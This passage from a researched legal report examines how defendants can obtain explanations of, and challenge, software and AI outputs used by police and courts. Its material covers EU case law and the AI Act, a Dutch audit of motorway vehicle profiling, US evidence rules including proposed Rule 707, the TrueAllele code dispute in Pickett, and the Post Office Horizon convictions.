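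The ban on self-learning systems applies to systems that keep changing during use, while the concern about remedies applies to systems whose results nobody can explain. On a narrow reading, the ruling allows a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training, even if nobody can say why it produced a match. *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance* interprets the advocate general, who advises the court, as wanting to exclude "at least some" machine-learning systems because they lack transparency. His reasoning seems to cover such a fixed network too.

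The first reason depends on a word in the passenger directive, so it has little relevance to other laws. The second depends on Article 47 of the Charter, which applies whenever national authorities act under EU law. A Verfassungsblog article of 11 May 2023 relies on it when discussing risk profiling at borders and in visa decisions. The court took its disclosure rules, by analogy, from earlier judgments about refused visas and a man whom Britain had barred on security grounds, which suggests that the judges do not see those rules as specific to air travel.

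There are decent arguments against extending the ruling. The court wrote only that opacity "might" make a match impossible to understand. The case also concerned screening millions of people who were not under suspicion, which may call for stricter limits than comparing one suspect's face with one photograph. Two years later, EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act, which lets police use machine learning under certain conditions. But the Charter outranks the Act, so a judge could still find that an unexplained match had deprived someone of a remedy.

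A police force could fairly argue that a suspect can test a face search without knowing how the network produced its result, if the suspect were actually allowed to run the test.

### Car profiles on Dutch motorways

Dutch police apply profiles to drivers in a similar way. Cameras read the number plate of every passing vehicle, and a program called iTrechter ("i-funnel") searches the sensor data for patterns that fit certain kinds of crime. *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*, published by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) in May 2026, examined how a police team on the main roads uses iTrechter. When a vehicle fits a profile, officers decide from experience whether to follow up the "hit". They must see other suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers.

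Police must state each profile's purpose and justify its use. Several departments consider whether sensors are a lawful and suitable means. A public prosecutor must approve the profile in advance, and police may use it for at most a year. This is fairly close to what the Court of Justice required for passengers, since people choose the rules and someone outside the team checks them. The auditors tested 48 risks and found that police controlled most of them well or partly.

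According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliament, every profile the auditors examined had a clear purpose. But for about half of the profiles, police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data or why less intrusive means would not be enough. Police had also never carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for such large-scale processing.

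The auditors thought that using objective information to choose a profile's characteristics reduced the risk of direct discrimination. They told parliament that police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, and the approval procedure does not cover it. They did report that police try to refine a profile that wrongly singles out a group, but this helps only when police notice the problem.

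Suppose a profile picks out vans that cross the border after midnight and return within a day. It might catch drug couriers, but also seasonal workers travelling to a farm. If police stopped 100 workers' vans and 100 other vans that fit the profile, and found drugs in one of the workers' vans and 10 of the others, they would know that the profile was burdening the workers for little benefit. The motorway team could not make this comparison because it did not monitor what its hits led to. The auditors could not establish how many hits officers had followed up, or how many of those had produced a result.

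In 2022, a Dutch minister acknowledged in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that auditors had found too little checking for bias in a police algorithm. The auditors could not conclude whether its selection criteria had been discriminatory without examining the algorithm more deeply. The minister asked police to tighten their procedures for recording such checks.

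Police also could not fully show that the IT systems used for iTrechter were secure. Some of the software was so old that they could not always demonstrate that standard protections were in place, and they had been planning to replace it for five years. The auditors reported no tampering, but a court asking which rule had selected a car would need some assurance that nobody had altered the rule or the record. The audit did not cover the cameras, so it offers no evidence on how often they misread number plates.

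### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian phone customer obtained a much stronger ruling against a credit agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts that a mobile operator refused her a contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to Inventa, an intellectual property firm, Dun & Bradstreet gave her only limited explanations and claimed trade secrecy. An Austrian court had ordered the agency to provide an explanation, and the dispute over how to enforce that order reached the Court of Justice.

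The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires a credit agency to explain to CK the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula, which she could not be expected to understand, would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Bordt and colleagues favoured. For example, if the agency had recorded her income as €1,800 a month and told her that €2,000 would have been enough, she would know to check the income figure.

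The words "actually applied" are particularly useful when a system's stated and actual functions differ. But if the Dutch probation service had been under this duty, it could have described OxRec's published formula in good faith, and the recipient would have had no reason to suspect the software did something else. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024) also discusses how to verify that the information is accurate and consistent with the person's rating.

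Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that a company must give the information to a court or supervisory authority for assessment if it believes the information includes a trade secret. The court or authority then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot generally exclude trade secrets from disclosure. Eric Loomis had no such procedure for the secret weights in COMPAS.

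### Why police can refuse the same request

The GDPR does not apply when authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-817/19* lists the scope of this exclusion among the issues in the passenger case. The GDPR applies when an airline collects and sends a booking record, but the Law Enforcement Directive applies when the government unit screens that record.

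Under Article 14 of the police directive, people can ask the police for their personal data and ask where it came from, why the police are using it and who has received it. Unlike the GDPR, the article does not mention the logic of an automated decision. The Vienna ruling interpreted words that the directive does not contain, so a suspect cannot rely on the ruling directly.

Article 11 of the directive forbids decisions that seriously harm someone if they are based solely on automated processing, unless a law allows them and guarantees at least human intervention. The directive's preamble says the safeguards should include an explanation of the decision, but a preamble is not binding in itself. Article 11 also probably does not apply when an officer chooses which iTrechter hits to follow up, because the decision is then not based solely on automated processing.

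Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar limit, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022). The Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about a risk score that officers nearly always follow. The argument seems weaker for iTrechter, because officers must see something else suspicious before they act.

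Police can refuse even the limited access in Article 14 if granting it would obstruct an investigation or endanger public or national security, among other grounds. They may also withhold their reasons for refusing. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check the data on their behalf, but the authority may reply only that it has made the necessary checks. The person can challenge the authority's conclusion in court, but must do so without knowing what the authority found. Schröder's *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority* discusses a 2023 judgment on such challenges.

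A suspect who wants the police to give reasons would therefore do better to cite the passenger case. It interprets a law on preventing and prosecuting crime, and its requirement that people understand how the criteria work comes from the right to a remedy, not from the GDPR.

### What the AI Act requires from police

As with OxRec, whether the AI Act covers iTrechter depends on whether the system infers how to produce its output. The European Commission (2025) calls this capacity key to a system's autonomy. The auditors describe specialist "profile builders" who develop iTrechter's profiles with the police team. If the program only applies rules that these people wrote, it probably falls outside the Act, as would hand-written software such as the New Jersey breath tester, and the Act's duties would not help a driver.

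The Act lists certain law enforcement uses as high-risk. They include systems that:

- assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- work as lie detectors or similar tools
- evaluate the reliability of evidence
- assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, or assess their personality or past criminal behaviour
- profile people while police detect, investigate or prosecute crime.

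Face recognition searches for unknown people are high-risk under a separate heading. A program that drafts police reports, such as Axon's Draft One, does not clearly fit any of these descriptions.

A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. In a study of AI in Dutch central government, the Algemene Rekenkamer warned that agencies have an incentive not to classify their systems as high-risk, because this lets them avoid the strict requirements.

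Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. They must supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help to explain its output. But these users are the police, and the article gives a suspect no right to the instructions. The Act also does not prescribe a method of explanation. Shortly before the law was final, Pavlidis (2024) observed in *Unlocking the Black Box* that the exact techniques still had to be worked out and tested.

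Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it, recognise its limits, avoid trusting it too much and override it. For face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. Two reviewers might have prevented Osorio's arrest, since he looked noticeably different from the man at the bank. They would help less with a lookalike, because both could make the same mistake.

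Article 26 requires police forces to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a defendant. A grand jury indicted Osorio more than six months after the crime, so if Kilmer had run the search within days of the crime, the logs could have been deleted under this rule before the indictment.

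Article 26 also requires police to record each face recognition search of existing footage in the case file. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the match alone. For some searches they need permission from a court or another authority whose decision is binding, but not for a first attempt to identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. That exception seems to cover the most common search, in which police have a picture of the culprit but no name. The duty to record searches may help the defence more than the permission requirement, because it would make it harder for police to conceal a match with the phrase "investigative tools".

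Under Article 26 of the AI Act, companies and most public bodies that use a high-risk AI system to make decisions about people must tell them so. Police instead follow the information rules in the Law Enforcement Directive, which don't mention AI and allow authorities to delay or omit information.

### The right to an explanation and the closed register

Article 86 contains the Act's only individual right to an explanation. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human, such as an officer, makes the decision with the system's help. In this respect it is wider than the GDPR right in the Vienna case.

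Article 86 is narrower in another respect. Police could explain that a program gave someone a "medium" risk of reoffending and that an officer considered this together with the person's record. That explanation might satisfy Article 86 without revealing which answers produced the label, what would have changed it, or that the software had swapped two formulas.

Article 86 also covers only decisions by the organisation that uses the system. When a probation service calculates a risk score and a judge passes sentence, the judge may not count as the user. In that case, the defendant could perhaps use the article to get an explanation of the probation service's advice, but not of the prison sentence. *SCHUFA* dealt with a similar division between a credit agency and a lender, and courts could apply its reasoning here, though the wording of Article 86 makes this harder.

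Finally, EU or national law can restrict the right, most obviously to protect an ongoing investigation. The Act does not list the permitted grounds, but any restriction must comply with EU law, including the Charter.

The public will be able to look up many high-risk systems in an EU database, but not those that police use. Article 49 puts police systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, so a defence lawyer can't use the database to find out that a system exists. Even officials with access won't see the short description of the system's input data and operating logic that public entries must include.

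### What a suspect can obtain, and when

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU then passed a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendments postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including police uses, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery.

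For systems already in service when the duties begin, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, or less time if someone significantly changes the design. A police force that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before most of the Act's duties apply to it. The right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define these, so a suspect probably cannot use that right before December 2027 either.

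In October 2026, the position is roughly this:

| What a suspect wants | When | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own personal data | Now | The needs of an investigation, security or other people's rights |
| A check by the data protection authority | Now | The authority need not reveal what it found |
| An understanding of how passenger criteria work | Now | The criteria can stay secret until a court case, and after that for State security |
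| An explanation of a high-risk system's role | December 2027, or August 2030 for most existing systems | Restrictions in EU or national law |
| The system's entry in the EU register | Never | Police entries are not public |

If a Dutch driver's van produces an iTrechter hit and officers follow it for a few kilometres and let it go, the driver will probably never hear about the hit. If she suspects one, she can ask the police for her data, but Article 14 does not require them to tell her which profile her van fitted. If the police instead stop the van, find drugs and prosecute her, her lawyer can also use the rules of criminal procedure to seek the evidence behind the stop.

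## Evidence rules and defence access to software

Before an American jury can hear what a program calculated, the prosecutor must persuade the judge that the evidence is good enough. This requirement often gives the defence its best chance to examine the software, because the judge may exclude the evidence if the prosecutor cannot show that the software works. How much the defence sees depends on which rule the judge applies, and lawmakers wrote most of these rules with human witnesses in mind.

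### What a judge must find before the jury hears the result

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert witness must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge assesses whether the reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts. General acceptance among scientists helps but is not required, unlike under the *Frye* test, which Judge Dwyer applied in excluding FST evidence.

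A program can implement a reliable method incorrectly. If an American prosecutor offered a score from the Dutch probation service's software, an expert could produce the published formula and the validation study, and the judge might reasonably find the method sound even though the software had swapped the formulas. Rule 702 also requires that the method be reliably applied, which gives the defence grounds to ask whether the code follows the formula, but the rule does not require anyone to examine the code.

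Authentication under Rule 901 has a lower standard. A party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is. For the output of a process or system, Rule 901(b)(9) allows the party to describe the process and show that it "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, considers that evidence reliable enough for Rule 702 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but that evidence satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) may not be reliable enough for Rule 702.

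Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses a program to reach an opinion. It may not apply when an officer who only ran the software tells the jury about a face recognition match, or when a party submits the output with a written certificate under Rule 902(13) and calls no witness. In those cases the judge might apply only the lower standard.

### Cross-examining a program

The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, normally through cross-examination. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a forensic expert had violated this right by telling the jury what an absent analyst had reported, supposedly to explain the expert's own opinion. Most lower courts have said that an expert may not rely on such a report without disclosing it, but others disagree. These cases concern human analysts, so they do not settle what happens when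 a program does the analysis.

In *People v. Wakefield* (2019), a New York appeal court considered output from the DNA program TrueAllele. It treated the output as a statement whose maker the defendant had a right to confront, but decided that the maker was Mark Perlin, the program's creator. Because the defence could cross-examine Perlin, the court found no violation of that right.

This answer can work for a program with one main author who testifies. It helps much less with a face recognition network, because no developer can explain the network's weights. Even an author's knowledge of a program can be out of date, as FST's creators' knowledge was when they testified.

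### The request for TrueAllele's code

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man a few blocks away, and police found two guns and a ski mask along the men's routes. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask, but the gun samples were unsuitable for it. Prosecutors sent the data to Perlin's company, Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele software, which is hand-written and does a similar job to FST, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on one gun and on the mask.

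No New Jersey court had yet found TrueAllele reliable, so the prosecution asked for a *Frye* hearing. Perlin testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of how Cybergenetics had developed, tested and corrected the software. The trial judge refused, but the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

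Perlin argued that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code was valuable because those groups could not see it. He also thought the defence did not need the code, because Cybergenetics had published its method, let people test the program online and could point to more than thirty validation studies. He estimated that reading the roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

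The company did offer an inspection, but under severe conditions. A defence expert could look at the code only under supervision and on video, and could take notes only by hand. Mishandling the material, even through negligence, would trigger an automatic $1 million liability. The prosecution later relaxed some of the terms but kept the liability and the handwritten notes, and wanted the defence to buy $3 million of insurance.

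Nathaniel Adams, who had examined FST for Kevin Johnson's defence, was also Pickett's expert. He objected that he could not inspect the software rigorously without running it, and that he needed to consult specialists in other fields. The defence instead proposed a court order that would let the expert use software and take screenshots on a computer supplied by Cybergenetics. The order would bar anyone with an interest in a competing product from seeing the code, and a wilful breach could bring civil and criminal penalties.

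The appeal court accepted that the code was a trade secret but not that this justified withholding it. Trade secret law is meant to stop competitors stealing commercial information, and a court order can prevent that while the defence examines the code. New Jersey's Attorney General conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution's case. The court also used Perlin's estimate against him, because if the code took more than eight years to read, the defence could inspect little of it during a supervised visit with only a pen.

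### What Pickett had to show

A New Jersey defendant does not get the code merely by asking. Once the vendor establishes a trade secret, the defendant must demonstrate a "particularized need", and the judge considers four things:

- **Whether the request has a rational basis.** Adams's 24-page declaration explained why he needed the material. Nobody had independently checked that the code correctly carried out the published method.
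- **How specific the request is.** Pickett asked for the version used in his case, its test records and bug reports, and records of any false inclusions in the validation studies.
- **Whether a court can protect the vendor.** An Illinois court had already ordered access to STRmix's code under a protective order. A federal court in California that handles major patent disputes has a model order with no fixed financial penalty.
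- **Anything else particular to the case.** A breath test can be compared with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with.

The first of these is hard to satisfy in practice, because a defendant needs an expert to obtain the material the expert would examine. A year earlier, the same appeal court had overturned an order to disclose the algorithms of BULLETTRAX, a device that makes three-dimensional images of bullets, because the record did not show concretely why the defence needed them. By contrast, Pickett had the state public defender's office, Adams and supporting briefs from six groups, one of which included ten software specialists. A defendant whose lawyer cannot afford an expert may fail at this stage even if the program is seriously flawed.

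### Validation studies and the courts that refused

The appeal court counted 36 validation studies of TrueAllele, of which only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the studies tested whether the source code carried out the method correctly. Upturn, an organisation that works on fairness in technology, pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecution cited. This objection is serious because New York's laboratory had also changed FST after validating it.

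Eighteen other courts had refused defendants' requests to examine TrueAllele's code. A Pennsylvania appeal court was the first to consider the program's admissibility, in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). It reasoned that scientists could validate a program without seeing its code and that publishing the code would harm the company's business. The court did not mention that Perlin was an author of the only two studies that existed at the time. Later courts, including one in California in *Chubbs* (2015), relied on *Foley* without examining the question much further, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

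The judges were right not to treat eighteen rulings as eighteen independent checks, but their account of earlier software failures has weaknesses. They wrote that STRmix had produced "false results in sixty cases" and that independent analysts had discovered this in its code. But according to the newspaper report cited in their footnote, the old and new likelihood ratios appeared to be the same. Elsewhere in the opinion, they accepted the prosecution's point that testing had first revealed the errors. They also described FST as overestimating the likelihood of guilt, although later experiments gave mixed results for innocent people.

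Less than two weeks after the decision, STRmix (2021) published a correction complaining that several briefs had misstated facts about its product. On the same day, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, saying it had relied on incorrect information. The dispute continued in a later murder case, *State v. Caneiro*. In its brief, the State of New Jersey accuses a computer scientist who had supported Pickett of misciting a newspaper article to make STRmix's faults look catastrophic.

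These complaints weaken the examples more than they weaken the ruling. The court found no fault in TrueAllele and explicitly declined to infer one from the faults in other programs. Its main reason for disclosure was that nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked the code, which was true regardless of what had happened with STRmix. The ruling also entitled Pickett to development records, bug reports and change logs, and the judges accepted Adams's explanation that he needed to run and test the program. This largely answers the objection that faults are found by testing software rather than reading its code.

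The ruling gives the defence access to novel DNA software when the prosecution relies on it through an expert at a *Frye* hearing. It did not decide the confrontation question raised in *Wakefield*. In *Loomis*, by contrast, Wisconsin's highest court upheld a sentence even though COMPAS's weights remained secret.

### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee spent about three years considering whether the federal rules were adequate for AI. It wanted the rules to cover cases in which a party offers a program's output without an expert. Judge Valerie Caproni, who had ordered the disclosure of FST's code, was a member.

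The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The text quoted by Law360 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The output of "basic scientific instruments" was exempt.

Suppose a detective tells a jury that software matched the defendant to a blurred picture from a shop camera. At present, a judge might accept the detective's word that the system usually works and let the jury decide the rest. Under Rule 707, the prosecutor would have to prove that the method is reliable and that it worked reliably on a picture this blurred.

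The committee had received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the proposal as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. According to the Advisory Committee's agenda for its May meeting, the total eventually exceeded 70. Many people disliked the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly campaign group, pointed out that, read literally, it could cover any computer printout. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee's papers for a January hearing wanted new standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt standards written for human experts.

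On 7 May the committee considered three revised versions. It preferred the one that would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, but let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That version would also require reasonable notice to the other side, and would not apply to facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as a distance on Google Maps.

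The draft note for judges is more useful to a defendant than the rule itself. Judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in conditions similar enough to those in the case, whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone could reproduce the output. A face recognition system's error rate on good portraits would therefore do little to support a match from a photograph of a screen, such as the one that led police to Robert Dillon.

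The note's position on explanation is weaker than it first appears. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not proved it reliable. But the party can overcome this through an expert who explains how the system was trained and shows, for example from validation studies, that it makes few errors. Nobody can explain how a face recognition system reached its result, so this exception could easily become the normal route for such systems. The draft also does not require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful to what the system did, so an expert could presumably offer a heat map and leave the defence to find out what was wrong with it.

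Replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" addresses the objection about printouts but may exclude too much. The revised rule defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It is unclear whether this definition covers hand-written programs such as FST and the Alcotest. If it does not, Rule 702 would still apply to DNA results, because an expert usually presents them, but a breath-test operator may know very little about the code.

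### Objections to the rule, and who would pay

The Justice Department would prefer to have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that parties were not yet offering much AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already require an expert when they needed one. She worried that the rule would cover many commonly accepted tools because they combine AI with other technology. She also pointed out that the department defines AI differently, and thought that letting judges exempt accepted tools case by case would be too subjective.

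Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that such evidence was already appearing in her colleagues' cases. She gave the example of Cellebrite, which police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert. If police then feed the messages into an AI tool that identifies patterns or infers who is connected to whom, the tool is doing an analyst's work, and its conclusions should face the same scrutiny as an analyst's.

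Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, made the same distinction between extracting data and drawing conclusions from it. She warned that a judge can currently admit an analytical conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702, and called that option untenable.

Owens and Roth's argument is more convincing. The rule would add little burden if parties rarely offer AI conclusions without an expert, and courts need it if they do so often. The department's concern about definitions is more substantial, since a single product such as Cellebrite can fall partly inside and partly outside a definition.

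Cost is also a difficulty, for defendants as well as prosecutors. Defendants in other states have used TrueAllele to try to clear themselves. Under the revised rule, a defendant offering an AI analysis of location data to support an alibi would ordinarily have to provide an expert too. A police laboratory can use the same expert and validation studies in hundreds of cases, while a defence lawyer may need them for only one. When the prosecution offers the evidence, the defence may still need to pay someone to find its flaws. Because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary, Roth suggested that judges be able to excuse late notice for good cause, which would help with deadlines but not fees.

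### Where the proposal stands

The committee decided in May not to publish the revised rule yet. It planned to discuss the draft with AI specialists and practising lawyers at its autumn meeting, along with a possible rule on deepfakes (realistic fabrications made with AI). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body agreed in June to send Rule 707 back for further study.

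Overley (2026) reported in Law360 on 3 November that officials were edging towards shelving the project because it would burden litigators, rulemaking is slow and AI is hard to define. Reviving it would still take years. The committee's chair calculated in May that a deepfake rule published last summer could not take effect before December 2028, and Rule 707 missed the same window.

### England's presumption that computers work

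England once required more of prosecutors than either federal rule does. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not.

The Post Office prosecutions showed the danger of this approach. Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, which was ordinary software, not AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the person running the branch of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted hundreds of people over roughly fifteen years. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England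 and Wales in bulk.

The presumption was only partly to blame. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about the faults, and the two problems made each other worse. A branch manager needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking for views on how courts should treat evidence produced by software.

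*Pickett* sets a more sensible burden. The defendant had to explain why his expert needed the code, but he did not have to prove that TrueAllele contained an error before he could look for one.

### Software that only finds the suspect

All of these tests apply only to evidence someone offers in court. If face recognition leads police to a man and a witness then picks him from a line-up, the prosecutor can call the witness and never mention the software, so there is no output for the judge to exclude. Most of the federal evidence rules also do not apply to warrant applications, grand juries or sentencing, so they would not have kept the match out of the warrant application in *Osorio* or a COMPAS score out of a federal sentencing hearing.

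| Rule | An expert presents the output | Someone else presents it | Police use it only as a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 702 | Applies | Unclear | Does not apply |
| Rule 901(b)(9) | Can apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| Revised Rule 707 | Rule 702 applies instead | Would apply to AI | Would not apply |
| *Pickett* | Applies to novel DNA software | Not decided | Not decided |
| English presumption | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

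Disclosure rules can reach further because they do not depend on whether the prosecutor plans to show the jury the output. New Jersey judges may order more disclosure than the court rules require if that would help establish the truth or make the trial fair. In *Arteaga*, for example, the court ordered prosecutors to disclose details of a face search that had led to a witness identification. But a defendant can ask for these details only after learning that a search took place.

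Stricter rules at trial may encourage police and prosecutors to use software in investigations without presenting its results in court. Prosecutors in Pickett's case could have responded to the order to disclose TrueAllele's code by dropping its results and relying on the two officers who saw the shooting and the ordinary DNA match to the mask. That would have been fair to Pickett, because neither depended on TrueAllele. It would be less fair to a defendant whom police found through a face search. If prosecutors dropped the face match, the jury would still hear from a witness who might never have seen the defendant's photograph without the search.

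## Requirements that would let a defendant contest an output

Sometimes a defendant cannot rely on having a program's output excluded and has to show that it is wrong, for example at a bail hearing, where most rules of evidence do not apply. Scholars disagree about what would make this possible. Some want police and courts to use models that people can read. Others would accept an unreadable model if it passes independent tests, and still others would keep such models out of these decisions.

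### Models that people can read

*The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) argues that the criminal justice system should use interpretable models by default and that the government should have to justify any exception. Rudin is the computer scientist whose team tried to reconstruct COMPAS.

Their argument depends partly on accuracy. They distinguish tabular data, such as ages and numbers of convictions, from raw data, such as images, sound and long texts. Neural networks currently work best on raw data. On tabular data most modern methods are about equally accurate, including those that produce very simple models. They give the example of a rule that predicts rearrest within two years as well as COMPAS does. It predicts rearrest for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

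- more than three earlier crimes
- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier crimes.

A lawyer can see at once that this rule flags every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and can argue that no court should detain him on that basis. A lawyer could not tell whether COMPAS treats young men just as harshly.

A plausible reason such a short rule does so well is that reoffending depends partly on chance events that no model can predict. When chance matters that much, many models reach about the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This reasoning gives little reason to expect an interpretable face recognition model to match the accuracy of other models, because a clear photograph contains most of the information needed to identify someone.

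For images, Garrett and Rudin point to a 2019 network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It was as accurate as similar networks that people could not interpret. But the experiment does not show that the same design would work for faces, because distinguishing one person from millions of others is a different task from distinguishing kinds of birds. *From understanding to justifying*, an article on forensic AI, argues that most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and suitable for calculating likelihood ratios.

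Garrett and Rudin's other main premise is that criminal records are full of mistakes, which people can catch only if they can see what a model used. Virginia's sentencing commission found that 45 per cent of the cases it examined lacked the defendant's gender and 49 per cent of drug cases lacked the type of drug. This is a good argument for showing people the inputs, but a weaker one for thinking that readable models are enough. OxRec's formula was published, and its software still applied the wrong formula for seven years.

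### Testing a system that nobody can read

*From understanding to justifying* argues that some opaque models are acceptable because deep learning works very well in fields such as biometrics, scientists can validate it, and it is less prone to bias than human experts. On this view, a court can rely on a method that is usually right even if nobody can explain how it works.

A method that is usually right can still fail in unusual conditions. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe and colleagues cite research that lists more than 20 factors affecting DNA software, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and whether any contributors are related. They propose that the defence choose both the inputs for a test and the measure of success. They compare defence lawyers to the hackers companies hire to find weaknesses in their systems.

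Suppose the prosecution relies on a damaged DNA sample from four people. The defence expert could prepare 300 similar mixtures, compare each with someone who did not contribute, and count how often the program wrongly supports inclusion. Even if the expert finds no errors, the true error rate could be about 1 per cent, because a program with that rate would make no mistakes in 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests. The expert can save money by comparing each mixture with hundreds of people, but those comparisons are not independent.

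The defence may pick only inputs that make the program fail, but the prosecutor can argue that those inputs do not resemble the case and run other tests. A bigger limitation of testing is that an error rate describes many cases, so a defendant cannot learn from it that a clerk has put someone else's conviction on his record.

### Keeping current AI out of the decision

Rane (2025) argues in *Position* that AI in its current form cannot guarantee due process and should not make decisions that require it. Due process normally includes notice, which tells people the reasons for a decision, and a hearing at which they can dispute those reasons. If even a model's developers do not know why it produced an output, nobody can give proper notice, even if a law requires transparency.

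Rane relies heavily on *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in which adults with developmental disabilities challenged cuts to their state support in Idaho. A budget tool had calculated the cuts from only 733 records, after the state discarded more than half of its data. The state estimated that the tool would give 15 per cent of people too little. It claimed the details were trade secrets, but the court rejected that claim and found that the notices did not give people enough information to challenge the cuts.

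The case is good evidence that secret and badly built tools violate due process, but it does not establish that AI is incompatible with due process, because the state could have fixed the secrecy, poor data and uninformative notices. Rane also accepts that banning statistical tools would make no sense and that regression formulas are fairly easy to examine. Rane's argument therefore applies mainly to large neural networks, and most strongly when an official treats the output as a sufficient reason. It less clearly rules out using a face match to decide whose alibi to check.

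### Trade secrets, police methods and cost

R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* responds to two critics, Levey and Hagemann, who argue that disclosing code and training data would damage vendors' trade secrets and competition, and would not help people understand a black box. Their second argument does not apply to a model that people can read. To protect trade secrets, testers can often run a program without seeing its code, and courts can use protective orders, as in *Pickett*.

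Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Garrett and Rudin describe simple mathematical errors in the FBI's DNA statistics that lasted more than fifteen years because the FBI had not published the figures. But a company may not earn much from a rule that anyone can copy onto an index card. Governments or charities would then have to pay to develop it, as happened with a pretrial formula that a private foundation published and New Mexico used.

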